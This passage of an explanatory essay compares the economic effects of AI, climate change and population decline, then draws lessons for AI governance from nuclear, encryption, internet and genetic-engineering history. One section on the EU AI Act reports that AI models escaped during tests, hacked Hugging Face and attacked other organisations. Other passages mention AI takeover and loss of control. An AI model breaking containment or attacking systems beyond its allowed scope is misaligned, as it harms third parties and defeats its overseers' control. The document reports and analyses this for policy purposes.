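| AI does all the research, and its effort grows by 3% a year | 2.7 | None |

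An AI assistant for researchers raises the limit that population decline places on growth but doesn't remove it, because the number of people using the assistant keeps falling. Once AI can do all the research, the number of people no longer limits growth, which can continue as long as someone keeps adding computers or improving the software. Over a century, however, the assistant would do slightly better, so people alive now would have little reason to prefer AI that does all the research.

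The table also suggests that depopulation does its harm slowly. After 100 years, technology is only about 6% worse with a shrinking population than with a constant one. The end of growth in research effort does more harm, and countries can postpone it by training more of the people they have. Many talented people in India, China and Africa never get the chance to do research. But Jones warns that even a society that eventually adopts the best policy may be trapped if it waits too long.

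### The three side by side

| | AI | Climate change | Population decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on income | Adds 0.07 to more than 1 point a year over a decade, in forecasts based on tasks; far more in models of full automation | Takes off 0.04 to 1 point a year until 2100 | Takes off about 0.06 points a year over a century in the calculation above, plus the cost of ageing |
| Speed | A billion users within four years; productivity effects over years or decades | Decades | Decades before the peak, centuries afterwards |
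| Certainty | Low for size, timing and whether the net effect is good | High that warming is harmful overall, low for its cost | High for the next 20 years of workers, who are already born; low after 2050 |
| Reversibility | Low once organisations depend on it; none after a takeover | Temperature perhaps, sea level not for centuries | Possible in principle, but every small generation has fewer potential parents |
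| Who is harmed | Some workers and victims of misuse; everyone in the worst case | Mostly people in hot, poor countries and later generations | Pensioners and the workers who support them |

High-end estimates of the effects of AI and climate change are similar in size and opposite in direction, but they cover different periods. An extra percentage point of annual growth from AI for ten years would make people about 10% richer. That would roughly offset the climate losses the OECD estimates under current policies, but would be far too small to offset the losses Bilal and Känzig estimate.

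Total income is also a poor guide to who suffers. A family that loses a tenth of a $1,000 income lowers world output by $100, and one that loses a tenth of $50,000 lowers it by $5,000. The second loss therefore counts fifty times as much in world totals. Baptista and colleagues estimate that OECD countries will lose 3.1% of output per person by 2100 under current policies, half the average loss worldwide, and that warmer regions will lose most.

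Some climate damage will persist whatever policies are adopted. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C this century would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions, and nobody knows if that is feasible. Sea level responds even more slowly. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* cites an estimate that emissions up to 2090 under current policies would commit the world to an extra 80 centimetres of sea level rise by 2300.

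### How they affect each other

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported. It projected that AI facilities will cause about three-quarters of the increase. If power stations emit 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about the recent world average, the extra electricity will add about 230 million tonnes a year, or 0.4% of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases the world emitted in 2025.

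AI's electricity use is a small part of the global climate problem for now, though it can be a large part of the problem locally. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a return to coal.

AI could affect the climate more by making people richer. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to the DICE model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* and compared two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth in income per person reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

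| | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Extra warming by 2100 with weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Same share with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Cut in carbon intensity AI would need to bring about to cancel its own emissions | 28% | 90% |

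These results include the emissions AI could save, for example by running equipment more efficiently, and its help in adapting to a hotter climate. The weak-policy case is rather pessimistic, because it assumes a carbon price that started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, even as the world becomes many times richer and could easily pay more. On the other hand, the model starts from DICE's low damage estimates. If Bilal and Känzig are right, climate costs would offset a much larger share of AI's gains.

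Population decline will come too slowly to do much to limit climate change. The UN's low projection for 2060 has about 11% fewer people than its main one, while emissions would have to fall by 69% by 2040 to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible.

AI and population ageing complement each other better. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) points out that a shrinking workforce gives firms more reason to automate. If the number of workers falls by 0.5% a year, output per worker has to grow half a percentage point faster to keep total output growing at the same rate. The recent 0.7-point acceleration in annual American productivity growth would be enough if it lasted and spread to countries that are ageing faster. The German demographer Frank Swiaczny is more cautious, telling dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* ("The world's population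 is growing") that automation and AI could help offset part of the labour shortage.

Replacing the lost output would not by itself pay for pensions. Many countries fund them from taxes on wages, and Wood Mackenzie warns that automation could shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Governments would then have to tax those owners to support retired people, which is more a political problem than a technical one.

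### Why the largest problem may not deserve the next dollar

To decide where the next dollar should go, charitable funders influenced by effective altruism compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt arranged so that the units cancel:

- **Importance:** the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources.
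- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which one extra dollar increases resources.

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Here is an invented example in which the small problem does a twentieth of the harm and is only half as tractable:

| | Large problem | Small problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harm each year | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Money already spent on it each year | $500 billion | $100 million |
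| Share solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harm prevented by an extra $1 million | $200,000 | $25 million |

The extra million does 125 times as much good on the small problem, because it raises spending there by 1% and hardly changes spending on the large one. This argument applies only to additional money and is not a reason to move the whole $500 billion. The small problem becomes less neglected as its funding grows. If tractability stayed the same, an extra dollar would do equal good on either problem once spending on the small one reached $12.5 billion a year.

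The formula has a weakness that matters for AI, which is that people may be neglecting a problem because nobody knows how to solve it. Low spending is then a warning as well as an opportunity. The result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. The AI industry is among the least neglected parts of the world economy, while research on how to keep AI under control gets a tiny fraction of the money.

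The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a 2025 call for proposals. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of the climate total is ordinary investment, such as solar farms, that owners expect to earn back, and the AI figure leaves out other donors, governments and the companies' own safety teams. But even if AI safety spending totaled $1 billion, climate finance would be 1,900 times as large.

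Climate change has a better record on tractability than AI safety. Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies fell from about 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C ten years later, according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025). Not all of that fall was due to policy, and the projection changed little in the last four of those years. Still, AI safety has no comparable measure that anyone has brought down. Population policy looks harder than either. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion since 2006 trying to raise its birth rate, but fertility fell from about 1.1 children per woman to 0.72 in 2023.

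A reasonable funder could therefore give the next dollar to AI safety because so few others fund it, or to clean energy because it has been shown to work. The choice depends mostly on how tractable AI safety is, and there is little evidence about that.

### The argument over money and attention

"Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning," Fernández-Villaverde said in a lecture quoted in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Deep learning is the method behind today's AI. He called everything else, presumably including climate change, "noise", which is hard to defend if Bilal and Känzig are even half right about climate change.

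The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to this kind of ranking in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They argue that predictions of AI doom and AI utopia both distract people from harm the industry is already doing, including to the environment. Geoffrey Hinton thinks the dangers of advanced AI get far too little attention, and told CBS News in 2025 that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. In a November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called society's resilience to AI the most neglected defence against its risks.

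Some of the fiercest competition does not involve AI. In October 2025 Bill Gates published *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, which argued that climate change will not end civilisation and that focusing on near-term emissions targets diverts money from health and farming in poor countries. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that international health aid fell by 21% that year, mainly because the United States cut its contribution by about two-thirds. There is little sign that the US government made this cut to pay for AI.

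Others reject the idea that AI and climate change compete for priority. Ye and colleagues expected climate policy to discourage investment in AI but found that it encourages it, because damage from warming lowers the return on AI, as it does on everything else. In their industrial-revolution case, the best rate of investment in AI by 2100 is 5.1% of output with weak climate policy and 12.7% if the world keeps warming below 2°C. This holds for a planner who can fund both, but a minister with a fixed budget has to trade one off against the other.

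Researchers can use experiments to test whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people in the United States and Britain news about AI's existential risks. The participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The researchers didn't ask about climate change, and seeing news once in an experiment is a weak substitute for seeing it for years.

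Polls do not show that AI has displaced climate change in public opinion. In Pew Research Center surveys of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of about two-thirds of adults called climate change a major threat to their country, while 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. These figures are not directly comparable because the questions differ too much.

Competition between AI and climate action is easier to demonstrate for resources that don't become more plentiful just because people care more. The International Energy Agency lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on new data centres. Wind and solar farms need some of the same equipment, including transformers.

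## What past technologies suggest for governing AI

What a government decides to do about AI often depends on which earlier technology it has in mind. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The same year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in training the most powerful models, much as biologists had paused risky genetic experiments in 1974. Mozilla, a software maker, published a statement calling for openness and broad access, which had also guided the engineers who built the internet.

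Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, links comparisons between AI and past technologies to policies. People who compare AI to nuclear technology tend to want audits, incident reports and export controls, while those who compare it to the Industrial Revolution want retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. Makrehchi thinks both comparisons fit at once. That is reasonable, since a country can retrain clerks and audit laboratories at the same time. But accepting both doesn't help when two comparisons suggest conflicting policies. For example, the internet benefited from openness, but sharing bomb designs openly would have been a terrible policy.

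### Four technologies and how people governed them

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways.

The US government paid for the early internet and was its first big customer, but left the design to engineers, who settled technical rules by circulating open "requests for comment". In 1995 it stopped funding its main research network, and private companies took over. Vermeer thinks this may be the best example of a partnership led by the private sector. But the government lost some control, and the engineers' standards body once refused a government request to make lawful wiretapping easier. The internet had an advantage over AI in that hardly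 anyone saw it as a danger to life at the start.

Efforts to govern encryption went much worse. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and in 1977 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a powerful new method. According to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, then warned the organisers of a conference that distributing such work could be a federal crime. After bad publicity, the NSA began to talk openly with academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research.

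That agreement did not last. Banks and online shops began to need strong encryption, but the government still classed it as a munition and restricted exports. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and determined users got strong encryption anyway. The National Academies criticized the restrictions in a 1996 report, and the government dropped most of them within a few years. By then, standards included weak "export-grade" options, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2023.

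Biologists did better, at least at first. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. Laboratories observed the pause, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community with shared values and a narrow, technical question.

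The same approach failed with human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese rules and later went to prison. Other researchers had known about the work but not stopped it. When some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium, many leading colleagues disagreed, partly because the argument was now about ethics as well as safety.

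The first four rows below give Vermeer's ratings, and the last gives the kind of AI to which he thinks each lesson might apply.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
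| Main method | Treaties and inspections | Open standards | Export controls | Voluntary pause, then guidelines |
| Result | Far fewer nuclear states than feared | Rapid growth, limited state control | Controls collapsed | Success in the 1970s, a breach in 2018 |
| Kind of AI it might suit | Dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track | Low-risk | None; a warning | Dangerous but cheap to build |

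The "No" for military uses of genetic engineering excludes biological weapons, which Vermeer deliberately sets aside. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The pause worked for scientists who published their results but could not control a state that hid its work.

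The conditions in the last row can also change over a model's lifetime. A dangerous model might at first be so expensive that only a few companies can build it, which suits the nuclear approach. A few years later, many groups might be able to build an equally good one, and Vermeer would look to genetic engineering instead.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas: early technological development, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

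Research on the early development of past technologies often concerns secrecy. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission, but he had limited success at best. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their ideas will leak and rivals will be close behind.

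Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to AI. Under their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power refrains from racing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the data centres it would need. Other researchers have modelled AI races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

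The IAEA is the most popular institutional model, but most works that discuss it also stress its limits. Hatz finds more optimism about domestic regulation. Nuclear regulators require operators to show in advance that risks are below a set threshold, and several researchers want the same rule for AI developers, along with incident reporting and liability insurance. These are probably the easiest nuclear practices to copy, because a country can adopt them without its rivals' consent.

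Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers concepts, warnings about what fails and examples of ambitious proposals. That seems right, but the 43 works are not a neutral sample, because she excluded articles that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. Writers who briefly dismissed the comparison were therefore unlikely to be included.

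### The Baruch Plan and the inspectors

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by an American committee, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation with the Soviet Union rather than immediate punishment.

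Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June, telling delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

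Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied efforts to bring nuclear weapons under international control from 1944 to 1951. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Such schemes become politically possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is already in crisis. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed even though both conditions were met.

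The system that followed was less ambitious. The IAEA began work in 1957, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A government declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check that the totals still match. The agency usually counts plutonium in units of 8 kilograms, roughly enough to make a bomb.

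President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. But international inspectors have also failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb in 2006.

One study in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from gaining the same power. If so, the United States and China are unlikely to accept strict limits on AI while either thinks it can win outright, but they might agree earlier to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

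### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Specialised chips are AI's closest match for uranium, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of them and only a few countries can make them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for building such models. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and inspectors would have to check what people were using them for as well as how many they had.

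The number of chips needed to train a model to a given level of performance also keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the required computing power about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today could be matched using 1,000 of the same chips in four years. The amount of uranium in a bomb has changed far less, so inspectors can use nearly the same threshold for decades. Regulators would have to keep lowering a limit on chips, and it would eventually cover the computers of ordinary companies and universities.

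Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a fairly clear line between civilian and military work. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors have reason to question a country that enriches uranium far beyond what its reactors need. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such line. A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

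Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the atomic bomb. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A treaty between governments would therefore work only if each government could control its own companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 handles a similar problem by making countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest it as a model. Nuclear power is another possible model, since private firms run many American reactors under strict rules.

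The comparison with arms control is weakest once a model exists. Inspectors can count missiles, and a country that gives one away no longer has it. But anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them perfectly and send them abroad. Once a company has published the weights, no government can recall them. Controls on chips could still slow development of the next model and would limit how many copies someone could run.

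Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI has caused no comparable disaster. Vermeer adds that experts described nuclear war in far more concrete detail than anyone has yet described an AI catastrophe.

Rivals don't need a treaty to cooperate on safety. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that the United States also shared complex nuclear safety technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld it from China in the 1990s. Sharing complex technology requires more trust because engineers on both sides risk revealing secrets when they work together. AI companies in rival countries could therefore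 probably exchange methods of testing models more easily than they could examine each other's models.

### Electricity and the rise of great powers

People who compare AI to electricity usually care more about how widely people use AI than about who builds it. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives this view a historical basis. Foundation for American Innovation's *from laboratory to hegemony* contrasts the conventional theory, that a country becomes dominant by leading the newest industries, with Ding's theory that a country gains most by spreading general purpose technologies through its whole economy. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector can use such a technology, so it has an unusually large number of potential adopters.

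Ding examines three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain and France, from the late eighteenth century.** France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more people who could build, install and repair machines, so mechanisation spread further there.
- **The United States, Britain and Germany, before 1914.** Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. The United States nevertheless became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts and to colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
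- **The United States and Japan, in the late twentieth century.** Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American firms adopted computers across more of the economy, with the help of more widespread training in computer science.

In each case, the country that gained most had many competent engineers rather than the few best ones. Suppose AI raises output by 10% wherever people use it properly. A country that invents it but uses it in only a fifth of its economy gains 2%, while a rival that gets it two years later and uses it in three-fifths eventually gains 6%. If AI follows this pattern, governments should put more money into technical colleges, common standards and help for small firms, and worry less about whose laboratory is a few months ahead.

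Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had vast natural resources and a huge home market, and Japan's growth slowed after a financial crash in the early 1990s. Ding's argument also assumes that the inventor's lead stays small enough for others to catch up. If AI came to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow. The theory also concerns economic power, not safety, and a country that installed AI quickly in its hospitals and power stations could become both richer and easier to attack.

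### Resilience or limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They want governments to encourage its adoption and make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen those defences. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models because they think such rules are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan add that institutions need reform to cope with AI.

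Resilience works best when harm comes a little at a time and people can learn from it. Those who expect AI to bring a revolution doubt that its harms will come this way, since nobody would get a second chance after losing control of AI for good. They therefore want limits before the danger appears. Proposals in Hatz's review include an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty and "Chips for Peace", under which countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and deny chips to countries that refused to join. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws on the failure of the Baruch Plan to argue that agreements should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty.

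The two camps still agree on much. In a 2025 article, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project jointly endorsed several of the measures below.

| Measure | AI as normal technology | AI as a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, transparency and incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Government staff who can follow AI development | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping people in control of critical systems | Yes | Yes |
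| Wider use of AI in the economy | Yes | Generally yes |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics | Yes, as a main defence | Yes, but not enough |
| Restrictions on chips or on who may build powerful models | No | Often |
| International control of the most powerful AI | No | Often |

Incident reports and audits are worth having under either view because they cost little compared with limits on development and help show which view is right. A government could adopt them now and prepare limits that would take effect only if agreed evidence emerged. A suitable trigger would be AI systems substantially improving their own training without human oversight, which Makrehchi lists as a sign of a sharp break with the past. The weakness of this approach is that a company might be the only one to see the evidence and would have reasons not to report it promptly.

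### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public.

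The compact's line that no country may cross recalls nuclear diplomacy, but most of the compact resembles safety rules for reactors or aircraft. Burnham has not proposed an international authority, a cap on development or penalties, so the compact is easier to sign than the Baruch Plan was. Everything in it is compatible with both views of AI.

The G20's record suggests that agreement on AI governance is possible but may not change much. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never described AI governance as a race or a rivalry. This is weak evidence of real cooperation, since every member had to accept the wording and the group's 2019 AI principles are not binding.

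The United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, is the harder problem. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. In 1946 the United States had the most advanced nuclear technology and proposed international control of it, but its main rival, the Soviet Union, refused. This time the United States is the reluctant one, and the proposal comes from Britain, which has much less control over the technology.

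Timing is another difficulty. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the summit will be held on 27–28 November 2027. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI will by then be able to complete tasks several times as long as those it can complete now. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

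### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act borrows mainly from product safety law, the kind that governs lifts and medical devices. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. It sent some about safety and security, and sent others to more than 30 companies about their training data.

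The first big case does not fit neatly into product law, which mostly deals with what companies sell. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as early as December, and could fine them up to 3% of annual sales. But the Act has exemptions for research.

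Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI") reports that, according to a Commission official, the Act doesn't cover a model during testing but does once the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act also requires providers of high-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* ("Europe to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after the hacks"). Relying on that duty may let the Commission avoid part of the problem.

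Genetic engineering is a better comparison for these incidents. Biologists at Asilomar called for stricter containment for riskier experiments, without waiting for someone to sell a dangerous microbe. Similar rules for AI would require a company to isolate a model more strongly before testing its hacking skills, even if it never planned to release that model. A fine after an escape only gives companies a reason to be more careful next time.

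### The NSA's reported request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*. The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let small teams continue the work in close coordination with the agency.

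The obvious precedent is the NSA's attempt to restrict cryptography in 1977. The agency wanted to stop the spread of codes it couldn't break, which put it in conflict with banks and ordinary users. It now wants to stop the spread of ways to break the codes they rely on. The companies share that aim, and say in a joint statement published by OpenAI that they have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. But they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

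Szilard's campaign for secrecy is in some ways a closer match, because he also wanted to keep a dangerous idea from hostile governments. Keeping such a secret is useful only while people prepare for others to discover it. If banks need a year to change their cryptography, secrecy can prevent most of the damage if rivals need 18 months to find the weaknesses, but not if they need only six. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer.

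A pause is easier to arrange now than in 1977, because the NSA can talk to two companies instead of hundreds of academics. But a pause would also stop those companies from finding further flaws before attackers do. The narrower arrangement that Heise describes is probably better, since it would restrict the dangerous details and let the search for flaws continue. The encryption case also suggests that the NSA should explain its reasons publicly, as far as secrecy allows, because its review of research in the 1970s won acceptance only after the agency did so.

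### What a handful of cases can show

Past cases are most clearly useful for showing how a policy can work or fail. The history of encryption shows that a deliberately weakened product can stay in use long after the law that required it is gone, a danger that a legislator might easily miss. Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily stop profitable research, at least for a while. Such cases also widen the range of policies people consider. A cap on computing power may seem less far-fetched to someone who knows that the United States once offered to put its atomic bombs under international control.

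They are much less useful for predicting success. Of Vermeer's four technologies, encryption is the only one without physical parts that governments could control, and it is also one where agreement broke down badly. He thinks the lack of physical parts and the disagreement both contributed to the failure, but four cases can't show how much each mattered. The gene-edited babies are a partial test, because clinics and embryos are physical and control still failed once scientists no longer agreed. This single case suggests that agreement matters a great deal.

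Even the successes are hard to interpret. Vermeer quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which may be due to treaties, deterrence or luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

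A single case can show that something is possible. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed, so even bitter rivals sometimes allow inspections. But one treaty is not enough to estimate how likely the United States and China are to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.
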